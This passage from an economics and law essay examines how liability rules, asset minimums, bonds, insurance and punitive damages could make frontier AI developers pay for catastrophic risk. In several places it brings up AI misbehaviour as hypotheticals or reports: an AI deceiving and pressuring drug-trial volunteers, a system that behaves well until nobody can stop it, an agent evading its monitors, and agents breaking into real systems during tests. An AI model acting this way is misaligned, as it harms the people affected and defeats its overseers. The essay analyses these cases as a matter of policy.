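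Some developers of open-weight models, such as Meta, could easily pay $20 billion, but others could pay only a small fraction of that. Mistral, for example, had yearly revenue of about $30 million when Trout wrote. An individual who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result may have no money at all. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American victim may find it hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States.

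### What companies did when their liability changed

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied American industries between 1967 and 1980, when companies' liability to workers exposed to carcinogens rose sharply. Cancer can take decades to appear, which gives a company time to arrange its affairs to avoid paying. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, the study found that industries where more workers were exposed to carcinogens attracted many more small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins think large companies were getting rid of their most dangerous tasks. Small firms may also have entered on their own because they expected to pay less for the harm they caused. In either case, more of the dangerous work would have gone to companies less able to pay for the harm.

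Later evidence is less clear about how many small firms this creates. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, as the number of states with strict liability for cleanup rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability made spills less serious, but only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that companies had shifted risky processes to smaller firms. According to another version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, small firms may have specialised in riskier work without increasing in number.

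*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides the clearest evidence on parent companies. Under a 1980 federal law, the EPA can make polluters clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million per site. Some regional appeals courts used to make a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary responsible, or merely had the power to. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that the parent had to have operated the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave new protection only to parents in those regions, since parents elsewhere already had it.

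Akey and Appel used this difference to compare plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, including plants in different regions that shared a parent. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to prevent pollution. Their output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity. The effect was strongest among subsidiaries in poor financial health and those whose parents were close to financial distress.

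An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but other environmental rules still applied to these plants, and most of them would probably never have owed more than they could pay. The companies also reported their own emissions, although the EPA checked for anomalies and could fine them for false reports. For AI, the result suggests that a parent company responds to the chance of paying for its subsidiary's accidents. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because companies release waste every year and know roughly what it costs to reduce it.

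Texas tried to solve the problem by requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds, which pay for environmental damage if the producer doesn't. The state passed the law in 2001 and applied it to companies as they renewed their licences. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) uses this timing to separate the law's effects from other changes in the industry. Small producers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules afterwards, while large ones, which already had substantial assets at risk, did not change their behaviour. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), many small producers cut their output, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry.

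Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been costing society more than it was worth. This fits the economic model, in which a company with more at stake should be more careful and give up projects that aren't worth their risk. But the price of a bond depended partly on the producer's safety record, so the bond issuers may deserve some of the credit. They could not check an AI developer in the same way, because it has no long record of catastrophes.

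### Minimum assets and bonds

A government could forbid companies from developing frontier AI unless they hold a minimum amount of assets. This rule suits a regulator that can't observe care, because the regulator only has to check what the company owns. In the worked example, a minimum of just over $500 million would lead every permitted developer to spend the full $20 million on care. A minimum of $1 billion would also stop them from running models that aren't worth their risk.

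A minimum asset requirement also excludes companies that ought to operate. Suppose a start-up has $400 million in assets and a model that would earn $100 million a year. It would spend $10 million a year on care and cause $60 million of expected harm, so society would gain $30 million a year. A minimum of $500 million would prevent that gain by excluding the start-up. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proved that the best minimum is always below the harm an accident would cause. A company that can pay for almost all of that harm has almost the right incentives, so allowing it to operate does little damage, while excluding it may lose a lot. In Shavell's model, a minimum is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care ($100 million a year in the example).

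A minimum asset requirement does less damage if companies can raise more money to meet it, and Shavell finds that it should be higher in that case. Several frontier developers have raised billions of dollars, so a minimum of $1 billion would probably exclude few of them. It would exclude most universities and small start-ups, so established companies might support it.

Companies can also meet a minimum asset requirement on paper and then move the money. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report, for example, that some shippers were splitting their fleets into single-ship companies to limit what victims could claim after an oil spill. They cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. An AI developer might pay its cash out as dividends, pledge its chips to a lender, or count a model as an asset even though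 nobody would buy it after an accident. A regulator would therefore have to decide which assets count and keep checking that they are still available.

A bond or cash deposit is harder to evade because the developer can't reach the money. But tying up money is expensive. Suppose it costs the developer's investors 5% a year. Raising the developer's stake from $200 million to $600 million would cost $20 million a year and reduce the combined cost of care and expected harm from $100 million to $60 million. Raising it from $400 million to $600 million would cost $10 million and save $10 million, so it would be worthwhile only if it also discouraged bad projects.

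Choosing the size of the bond is also hard, even for familiar risks. Sealing an old oil well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Yet the US government left its minimum bonds for wells on federal land unchanged for more than 60 years, until they no longer covered cleanup costs, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*. It raised them in 2024, but a rule proposed in June 2026 could reverse this. Nobody has a comparable estimate for an AI accident, and a bond that seems large this year may be too small after two more generations of models.

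The bond should also stay in place if the developer sells the model. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that companies often sell low-revenue wells to companies with less revenue than their own, and that wells are less likely to be sealed after a sale. An AI company might likewise sell an old model to a buyer that cannot pay for any accidents the model causes.

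### Making parents, investors and rivals pay

The law could make someone else liable for what the developer can't pay, instead of making the developer richer. Parent companies are the easiest case. Muchlinski (2010), in *Limited liability and multinational enterprises*, argues that limited liability within a corporate group can be unjust to people who never chose to deal with it, because the group avoids paying for risks it is better able to bear. In the example of a $5 billion company with a $200 million subsidiary, making the parent liable would raise spending on care from nothing to $20 million. A parent can usually find out how careful its subsidiary is and order it to do better, so parent liability doesn't require a court or regulator to observe care.

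Outside investors have less control. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so making these investors liable would provide far more money to pay for any harm the developers cause. But Shavell points out that this improves care directly only if the investor can observe the developer's care and insist on more. Otherwise, the investor may charge for the risk, leaving the developer with less money of its own to lose. That can make the developer less careful, so it may be better to make investors liable for only part of the harm.

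Partial liability has a precedent. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could lose their investment and then have to pay up to roughly the same amount again. If investors had put $200 million into the developer in the example, this rule would put $400 million at stake, enough for $10 million of care. It would also make raising money more expensive, and cautious investors might sell their shares to people with little else to lose.

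*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other frontier developers pay what the responsible one can't. Suppose there are four developers like the one in the example, each with $400 million. If one of them caused a $1 billion accident, it would pay its $400 million and the other three would pay $200 million each, so the victims would recover the full amount.

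This wouldn't directly make any developer more careful, because each could still lose only $400 million from its own accidents and would still spend $10 million on care. But the other three would now want it to spend more. An extra $10 million of care would reduce its risk of an accident from 6% to 4%, saving the other three a total of $12 million a year. They would gain even if they paid for the extra care themselves.

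To do this, they would have to know how the developer spent the money. Engineers at a rival company could judge a red team's work better than most inspectors could, but developers don't want competitors to see their unreleased models, and competition law may limit what they can share. The careful developers would also be paying for the reckless ones. Charging riskier developers a larger share would be fairer and give each developer a direct reason to take care, but someone would first have to measure each one's risk, which depends largely on care that outsiders can't see.

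## Catastrophic harms too large to compensate

Bonds and parent liability help when an accident costs more than the developer has, as long as someone else has enough money, but nobody has enough for the largest harms. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Weil said in AXRP's interview that existing insurance policies are limited to around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths.

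Weil calls harms beyond this "practically non-compensable", and includes disasters for which money isn't the main obstacle. A catastrophe might be so disruptive that the courts stop working, or it might leave nobody alive to sue. (Taken literally, American law would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since no survivors would be left with losses to claim.)

Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer loses nothing more if the damage is greater, as Weil explains in an essay for Noema. Suppose a developer has $20 billion to lose. A precaution that limited a disaster's damage to $100 billion instead of $1 trillion would save society $900 billion, but the developer would lose its $20 billion either way. Ordinary insolvency has the same effect on a smaller scale, but a government can often correct it by finding someone richer to pay. That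 remedy works less well for a catastrophe, because even a company with $500 billion would bear only 5% of a $10 trillion loss.

The people who run an AI developer would also die if humanity went extinct, which gives them some reason to avoid causing it. Weil thinks this reason is far too weak. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion, more than the company's expected gain of $50 billion. But nearly all of the loss would fall on other people, so the company might well take the bet.

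### Punitive damages for near misses

Polinsky and Shavell would multiply damages when an injurer has a good chance of escaping payment. Multiplying damages doesn't help after an uncompensable catastrophe, because the developer has already lost everything or no court is left to award them. Weil therefore proposes to "pull forward" the liability. When a system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, and the way it happened suggests it could have been much worse, the court would also award damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

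In Weil's main example, an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. Some fall ill and sue. Compensatory damages would cover their injuries. But the system was pursuing its task in a way its developer never intended, and the developer could not have been confident beforehand that this would come to light with so little harm. The jury would therefore add punitive damages for the worse outcomes that could have happened.

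Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million incident like this, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 million a year from the incident and $100 million a year from the catastrophe. The court can collect that $100 million only when an incident happens, about one year in 50, so it has to award $5 billion in punitive damages, 50 times the compensation. The developer then expects to pay

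2% × ($100 million + $5 billion) = $102 million a year,

which equals the expected harm from both risks.

If a precaution reduces both risks in the same proportion, nobody outside the company has to observe it. Halving both risks would save society $51 million a year. It would save the developer the same amount, because the developer would face these lawsuits half as often.

### Preventing the incident but not the catastrophe

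The developer could save the same $51 million a year by halving the chance of the incident and leaving the catastrophe as likely as before, but society would gain only $1 million. The developer might keep its model out of drug trials and hospitals, where misbehaviour injures people who can sue, and go on using it elsewhere. Or it might train the model until it no longer deceived anyone in ways they were likely to notice. That training could make matters worse by removing the warnings that might have led someone to shut the model down.

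Weil calls this "Goodharting", after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, and is worried about it. The reply is to make the punitive damages depend on how far the care that prevents an incident would also prevent the catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets the punitive damages for each plaintiff at

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

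N is the expected uncompensable harm from what the developer did, $100 million in the example. CP is this plaintiff's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of the catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk of the catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

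With only one kind of incident, the last fraction is 1, and S is $100 million × ($100 million / $2 million), or $5 billion as before. If the developer halves the chance of that incident and changes nothing else, CT falls to $1 million and the award doubles to $10 billion. Its expected punitive damages stay the same, because the award is twice as large but half as likely, so it saves only $1 million in expected compensation.

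| Precaution | Yearly gain to society ($ million) | Developer's saving if the award stays at $5 billion ($ million) | Developer's saving under Weil's formula ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the incident risk only | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Halves the catastrophe risk only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Halves both risks | 51 | 51 | 51 |

The elasticities matter when there are several kinds of incident. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of a $100 million incident in which it deceives its overseers, with an elasticity of 1, and a 1% chance of an equally costly software error, with an elasticity of 0.2. The punitive damages would be about $8.3 billion for the deception and $1.7 billion for the error. The developer would then put most of its effort into preventing deception, which also does more to prevent the catastrophe. But the formula only compares incidents with each other, so the developer would still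 pay the full $100 million a year even if preventing any of them did little to prevent the catastrophe.

The last column of the table assumes that the jury knows how the developer's precautions affected each risk, so hidden care is again a problem. A developer that halves only the catastrophe risk saves $50 million only if it can prove this to a jury. If it halves both risks and the jury notices only the fall in incidents, the award doubles to $10 billion and the developer saves $1 million instead of $51 million. A fixed award would reward that hidden care properly, but it would also reward a developer for preventing only the incidents. The choice between a fixed and an adjusted award depends on whether most of the care that prevents incidents also prevents catastrophes.

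*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is fairly optimistic about a similar connection, expecting work to prevent lesser catastrophes to also reduce existential risks to the extent that the two are correlated. This is plausible for an agent that evades its monitors, since better monitoring should help whether the agent is stealing test answers or doing something much worse. It is less plausible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the safeguards that stop it from giving bad medical advice may do nothing to stop it from helping with a weapon.

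### What a jury would have to estimate

Juries already set compensation amounts, but they have no practice estimating the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil suggests estimating it by testing the model. One set of tests would estimate whether the model could cause a catastrophe by a particular route, and another how likely it was to do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from every route tested gives a minimum for N, since there may be routes nobody thought of.

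The jury would also have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the incident. This takes some care because an incident shows that the model was more dangerous than it looked, but also makes a catastrophe less likely, since the developer will probably withdraw the model.

Weil accepts that the estimates would be rough, and expects each side to bring its own experts. A developer decides how careful to be before it knows which jury it will get, so only the average award matters. But the average can be wrong even if juries are as likely to guess too low as too high. Suppose the true chance of the catastrophe is 0.01%, and a jury is equally likely to put it at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. The punitive damages would be $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion, for an average of $18.5 billion, nearly four times the right amount. However, a developer with $20 billion could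 not pay the largest award.

The least likely outcomes can also account for most of the expected harm. In another of Weil's examples, a developer's system has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths, and the chance that it drives humanity extinct is one in a million. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. If the jury put the chance of extinction at one in ten million instead, the total would fall from $81 billion to $9 billion. Experts could argue over which estimate is right, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle it.

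Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such awards to vary widely and to ignore much of what experts know. Trout argues that developers would receive such a noisy signal that they might gain more from hiring better lawyers than from making their models safer. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed giving juries less discretion by using a fixed formula, under which punitive damages rise with the number of warning signs on a list that apply. Weil considers that formula arbitrary and thinks many of the signs would be hard to judge as simply present or absent, but accepts that a legislature could write a better formula into law.

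### Enough near misses, and enough money

Weil points out that the scheme could work without a single lawsuit, if developers expected one and took enough care to avoid it. But they would have to think that a near miss is much more likely than a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil concedes that the scheme fails for uncompensable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. For example, a very capable system might behave well until no one could stop it from doing enormous damage. Weil answers that some systems would try to do harm too early and fail, or would have narrow goals and not care about being caught.

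Recent events suggest that AI agents produce many near misses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models entered real systems during security tests. But as far as is known, these incidents did little damage. If a frightening incident cost a company $50,000, the punitive damages could be many thousands of times the compensation. Some dangers may never lead to a lawsuit. If a terrorist tries to make a pathogen with a model's help and fails, there may be no victim to bring one.

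The developer must also be able to pay. In the example, a developer with $20 billion can afford the $5.1 billion. If the incident had a 0.1% chance each year instead of 2%, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which is more than the developer has. A developer can be charged in full only if near misses are more frequent than the catastrophe by at least the ratio of the catastrophe's cost to what the developer can lose. If the developer has $20 billion, near misses must be at least 50 times as frequent as a $1 trillion catastrophe, and at least 4 million times as frequent as extinction, which would cost $80 quadrillion. A developer taking a one in a million chance of extinction every year would therefore need four near misses a year, each costing it everything, which is impossible because the first would bankrupt it.

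This limit also weakens Weil's answer to Goodharting. As a developer prevents more incidents, the formula raises the award for those that remain. In the example, the award reaches the developer's $20 billion when the chance of an incident falls to about 0.5%, and it can't rise any further. If the developer then halved that chance without reducing the risk of catastrophe, it would save about $50 million a year, and if it eliminated the incidents entirely, it would pay nothing.

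### What the Constitution allows

An American court would almost certainly strike down punitive damages of 50 times the compensation, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *State Farm v. Campbell* that awards of ten times or more are rarely constitutional. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a chapter on the case, recounts that an insurer that owed $1 million in compensation faced $145 million in punitive damages, and that the Court suggested anything over four times the compensation could be close to the limit. At nine times, the developer in the example would expect to pay $18 million a year for a risk that costs society $100 million. At four times, it would expect to pay $8 million.

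A victim's lawyers would have some arguments for punitive damages far above the compensation. The Court has compared punitive damages with the potential harm to the plaintiff as well as the actual harm, and in 1993 it upheld an award of $10 million against a company that had caused $19,000 of damage. In *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the Court accepted that endangering many people can make conduct more blameworthy. According to *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, a page by Shernoff, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, the punitive damages in that case were 97 times the compensation and eventually stood.

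But the same decision bars juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. Weil's proposed punitive damages would be almost entirely for harm to such people and for harm that never happened. Trout considers this use of punitive damages unprecedented, and Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt it on their own, partly because they would also have to stop requiring malice or recklessness. A state legislature could remove that requirement, and a statute would give developers notice of what they might owe, which could ease some of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness. The Court might still strike down an award of 50 times the compensation.

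### Paying for the risk in advance

Trout proposes that the government collect the money before anything goes wrong. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk of a catastrophe. If the developer in the example trained one model a year, it would pay $100 million for the catastrophe risk, or $50 million if it halved the risk and the estimates reflected this. The fee doesn't depend on a near miss, it isn't subject to the limits on punitive damages, and a developer can't escape it by going bankrupt later.

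For disasters short of extinction, the fee would also pay for the implicit government insurance that developers now get free. They have this insurance because a government can't credibly refuse to help the victims of a huge disaster or to rescue an industry it depends on. In an extinction, the government would be no more able to pay than the developer, so the fee for that risk would work purely as a tax.

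A government agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, but experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each is in a regular survey. To get honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of paying people for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the group to say that a disaster is likely and 30% say so, those who gave that answer earn more. In theory, people do best by answering honestly as long as they believe that most others will.

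A developer would still want a low fee for itself. Trout would therefore leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, make most respondents independent experts, and fine developers that coordinate their answers.

Weil's objection to taxing AI risk, that nobody can measure it well enough in advance, applies to these fees too. Trout's method can only bring out what people privately know, and outside experts wouldn't know how hard a company's red team had worked. If the fee depended mainly on computing power, a careful developer and a careless one training models of the same size would pay the same. The fee would then affect how large a model they trained but not how carefully they tested it.

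Trout would use the fees to support safety research that helps every developer. Developers would contribute to the projects they wanted, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. In the earlier example, four developers each refused to spend $15 million on a project that would have saved each of them $10 million. Under the matching formula, called quadratic financing, if each of the four contributed about $940,000, the government would add roughly $11 million, enough to fund the project. A project with only one contributor would get no public money.

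### How the United States covers nuclear accidents

The United States has dealt with a similar problem since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to help start a nuclear power industry. Companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could cost them more than they owned. The Act makes reactor owners pay for harm to the public and takes away most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, but it limits how much they can owe. Congress has extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2065.

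The money comes in layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts for an accident at one large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurer | $500 million |
| Industry payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million |
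| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full amount could take about seven years to collect. No accident has yet gone beyond the first layer. After the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers quickly advanced money to families who had evacuated and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A worse accident could easily exceed the limit. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the limit for a similar American accident, involving three reactors, would be $47.8 billion.

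*An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy* (Faure and Fiore, 2009) describes limits on nuclear plant owners' liability as a subsidy, because the owners don't bear the full cost of the risk they create. The American system is less generous to owners than the international one, because the American industry must pay all compensation up to the limit, while public money pays part of it under the international system.

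### What the cap does to care

The American system weakens incentives even for accidents below the cap. Suppose a company's only reactor has an accident that costs the public $15.5 billion. Besides what its insurer pays, the company owes $158 million, about 1% of the damage. Owners of other reactors owe the same amount for each one. A company that makes its plant safer therefore saves its competitors far more than itself. According to Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016), this gives owners no reason to consider the cost of dangers specific to their own plant or location.

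*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) modelled how long a profit-seeking reactor owner would wait before installing a new safety system that cut the chance of an accident by a tenth. If every owner had to pay $5 million after an accident, the limit at the time, the owner would wait 3.81 years. Raising everyone's payment to $65 million would shorten the wait only to 3.58 years. But if installing the system also cut the owner's own payment by 30%, the wait would fall to 1.65 years. Congress has since raised the payments to well over $100 million, but they are still the same for safe and dangerous reactors.

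Evidence on how the cap has affected actual safety is scarce. The economist Anthony Heyes, in Regulation (2002), found good theoretical reasons to expect less care but almost no hard data. One study put the subsidy at up to $33 million per reactor each year, and Heyes helped write a correction that reduced it about tenfold. Heyes trusts neither figure, because both assume that somebody at the insurance company knows the true risk. (Trout's survey of AI experts could run into the same difficulty.)

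Even with the cap, reactor owners have a strong reason to be careful, because an accident can damage their own plant. The owner of Three Mile Island faced a cleanup bill of about $1 billion, many times what the public received in compensation. An AI developer whose model shut down a power grid might lose customers, but its data centres would probably be undamaged. A cap could therefore reduce safety more in AI than in nuclear power.

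### A similar cap for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, nevertheless recommends something like the nuclear system for catastrophes that are still insurable. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable, and they would have to carry insurance up to a cap. Trout argues that a cap needn't reduce care, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. In the running example, a developer with $20 billion and no insurance expects to lose $2 million a year from its 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If it had to insure up to a cap of $200 billion, at a premium that reflected its risk, it would pay about $20 million a year. That is much better, but other people would still bear $80 million a year of the expected harm.

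Trout also thinks that raising the cap far above $200 billion would mostly make developers do less, because they could take little additional care however much they spent. But if a risk is that hard to reduce, doing less may be the right response. A project that earns $50 million a year and causes $100 million of expected harm shouldn't go ahead, but it might under the cap.

The AI industry would have trouble raising the money. Nuclear operators can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Five frontier developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount, and $40 billion each to raise $200 billion. Insurers and developers would also have to agree on what they were covering. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over how to define an AI incident and how much cover incidents of different severity need. Instruments can measure a radiation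 leak, but people might argue for years about whether a financial crash counted as an AI accident.

Heyes adds that capping reactor owners' liability leaves it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop them from skimping on safety. Its inspectors can check reactors against established engineering standards. An AI regulator would have to do the same job without being able to observe much of the relevant care.

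## Whether insurers can monitor AI developers

A developer with liability insurance can compensate victims even if it has little money of its own. But insurance creates moral hazard, because the insurer pays for the accident. An insurer can correct this by charging careless developers more, but then the insurer has to find out which developers are careless.

Liability insurance was long controversial for this reason. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), recounts that people at the start of the nineteenth century would have thought it immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it completely. In the United States, insurers now make over 90% of tort payments to victims. Shavell thinks this is good on balance, because insurers usually write policies that give customers some reason to avoid accidents.

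### How a policy can reward care

Suppose the developer in the worked example buys insurance against its $1 billion accident, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The developer's average yearly cost is what it spends on care, plus its premium and any part of the loss the policy doesn't cover. The table gives this cost, in millions of dollars, for four kinds of policy.

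| Yearly care | Full cover, flat premium | Full cover, premium based on verifiable care | Full cover, premium based on all care | Developer keeps the first $600 million of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| 10 | 110 | 70 | 70 | 62 |
| 20 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 140 | 100 | 70 | 74 |

With a flat premium, spending on care saves the developer nothing, so it spends nothing. The insurer expects this and charges $100 million. If the insurer can check the first $10 million of spending on care, it cuts the premium to $60 million for a developer that spends that much. The developer then spends $10 million, the same as under a regulator's standard. It spends the right amount, $20 million, only if the insurer can observe all of its care.

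In the last column, the insurer observes nothing, but the result is the same. The $600 million is a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays the rest. Because the developer would bear that much of the loss, it saves $12 million by spending the second $10 million on care. The insurer can work out that the developer will spend $20 million, so it charges $16 million to cover the other $400 million of loss.

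Customers may choose to keep part of the risk because it makes their insurance much cheaper. In Shavell's example, someone has a 10% chance of owing $100,000 and could cut it to 7% by spending $1,000 on a precaution. Full cover costs $10,000, because the insurer knows that a fully covered customer won't take the precaution. Cover for $60,000 costs only $4,200, because a customer who would have to pay the remaining $40,000 will take it.

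A deductible has to be very large to work in the AI example. With a deductible below $500 million, the developer would spend $10 million or less on care, and a developer with assets of $200 million couldn't pay a $600 million deductible. A developer with $600 million would spend $20 million on care even without insurance. Insurance would still help in that case, because victims would receive the whole $1 billion and the developer would pay for all the expected harm. The developer would therefore turn down the second model, which earns $50 million a year and costs society $60 million.

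If the insurer can learn something about the developer's hidden care, a smaller deductible is enough. Suppose the premium falls by a quarter of what the second $10 million of care saves the insurer. A deductible of $350 million would then lead the developer to spend the full $20 million on care.

### What an insurer can find out

An insurer has a large advantage over a regulator because it doesn't have to prove anything. An underwriter, the person at an insurer who decides whom to cover and at what price, can quote a higher premium if a company's testing looks half-hearted. The underwriter's opinion doesn't have to be very precise either. In the example, good testing reduces expected claims by $20 million, but the developer will pay for it as long as its premium falls by more than $10 million.

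Insurance can help with care that outsiders can see but cannot prove. For care that nobody outside the company sees, the insurer first needs access. A regulator can demand only what the law allows, while an insurer can ask for any access it wants and refuse cover if the developer says no. However, the developer can then go to an insurer that asks for less, or go without insurance. It cannot avoid a regulator in these ways, and the regulator may also be able to issue subpoenas and fines.

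*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the tools that insurers use to control moral hazard. They differ a lot in what they reveal.

| Tool | What the insurer learns | Effect on hidden care |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | Nothing | Rewards it, if the developer can pay |
| Premium based on past claims | How often the developer has had accidents | Rewards it if accidents are frequent |
| Conditions of cover, such as a safety standard | Whether the developer meets listed requirements | Little |
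| Audits and inspections | How staff work and what they decide | Reveals part of it |
| Red-teaming by the insurer | How easily the model fails the insurer's tests | Reveals some of its results |
| Refusal to pay | What investigators find after an accident | Rewards it, if the developer has enough to lose |

Past claims are useful for car insurance but of little use for insuring against rare disasters. In the example, a developer that spends $10 million on care has a 54% chance of going ten years without an accident, and one that spends $20 million has a 66% chance. A clean record would hardly help an insurer tell them apart.

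Red-teaming looks more promising because it measures the risk itself. If outside testers can find out how easily the model breaks, the insurer doesn't need to know how long the developer's own red team worked. But the testers learn only about the failures they test for, and the developer might train the model to pass their tests. They also need access to the model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites a June 2026 analysis in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers could not properly assess frontier models because developers restricted access and the public benchmarks were too easy.

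The threat of refusing to pay can work as well as a lower premium. Shavell notes that an insurer that learns about care only after an accident can still encourage it by covering only customers who took the agreed precautions. Suppose a policy requires $20 million of care, and the insurer has a chance r of discovering after an accident that the developer spent only $10 million. A developer with enough money to pay for the accident would spend the extra $10 million if r were more than one in six, the same threshold as for discovery in a negligence case. A developer with only $200 million to lose would spend it only if r were more than five in six.

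The developer could also challenge a refusal to pay in court, where the insurer would have to prove that the developer had not taken care. If the insurer won and the developer had no money, the victims would get nothing. A law could require the insurer to pay the victims first and then seek repayment from the developer, but the insurer would recover little from a developer with little money.

### The record of cyber insurance

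Insurers have sold cover against hacking since the late 1990s. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this cover did little to make companies more secure, and that AI insurance will probably also do little to make AI safer.

Insurers usually assessed customers with a long questionnaire. A company might truthfully answer that it used encryption, but the insurer would not learn whether it had set the encryption up properly. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security often paid no less for insurance, so it was in much the same position as the developer with a flat premium. Insurers could have sent technical experts instead, but worried about losing customers to competitors that asked fewer questions.

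Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions to demand. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and those that kept quiet avoided lawsuits and embarrassment. An insurer's own claims files might not show which safeguards a victim had used, because the lawyers overseeing the investigation did not always want that information written down. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, the industry was so unprepared that it doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

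Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from the example of those lawyers that any insurer can pay out less either by making accidents rarer or by making it harder to show that its customer was at fault. If legal help is cheaper than better security, the insurer may pay for that instead.

They expect these problems to be worse for AI because the risks are more varied, the systems change quickly, and the victim of an attack may never learn that AI was involved. They make an exception for frequent, visible accidents, such as driverless car crashes, which insurers could learn to predict.

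Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have started to solve their information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the large cloud companies, and have agreed on some precautions to require, such as multi-factor authentication.

Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, but finished the research behind this argument before joining. Fortune (2025) reported that one of AIUC's founders had been an early employee of Anthropic and another had been chief operating officer of METR. The company knows the industry well and would benefit if governments came to rely on insurers.

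Most of the improvements Trout describes are in checking care that was already fairly easy to verify. A scan or a government inspector can find a server with a known security hole, but a scan can't show that a security team stopped looking for unknown ones. For AI, the nearest equivalent to scanning is repeated red-teaming, which Trout recommends and which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. Cyber insurance shows that insurers can adopt better methods, but it took them about two decades.

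Trout also argues that insurance can help even if insurers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, because premiums still rise with activity. In the worked example, an insurer that knew only how many models the developer ran would charge $100 million for each. The developer would rightly reject the second model, which earns $50 million. But it would also reject a model that earned $80 million, even though society would gain $20 million if that model were run with proper care. The developer would spend nothing on care for the models it did run.

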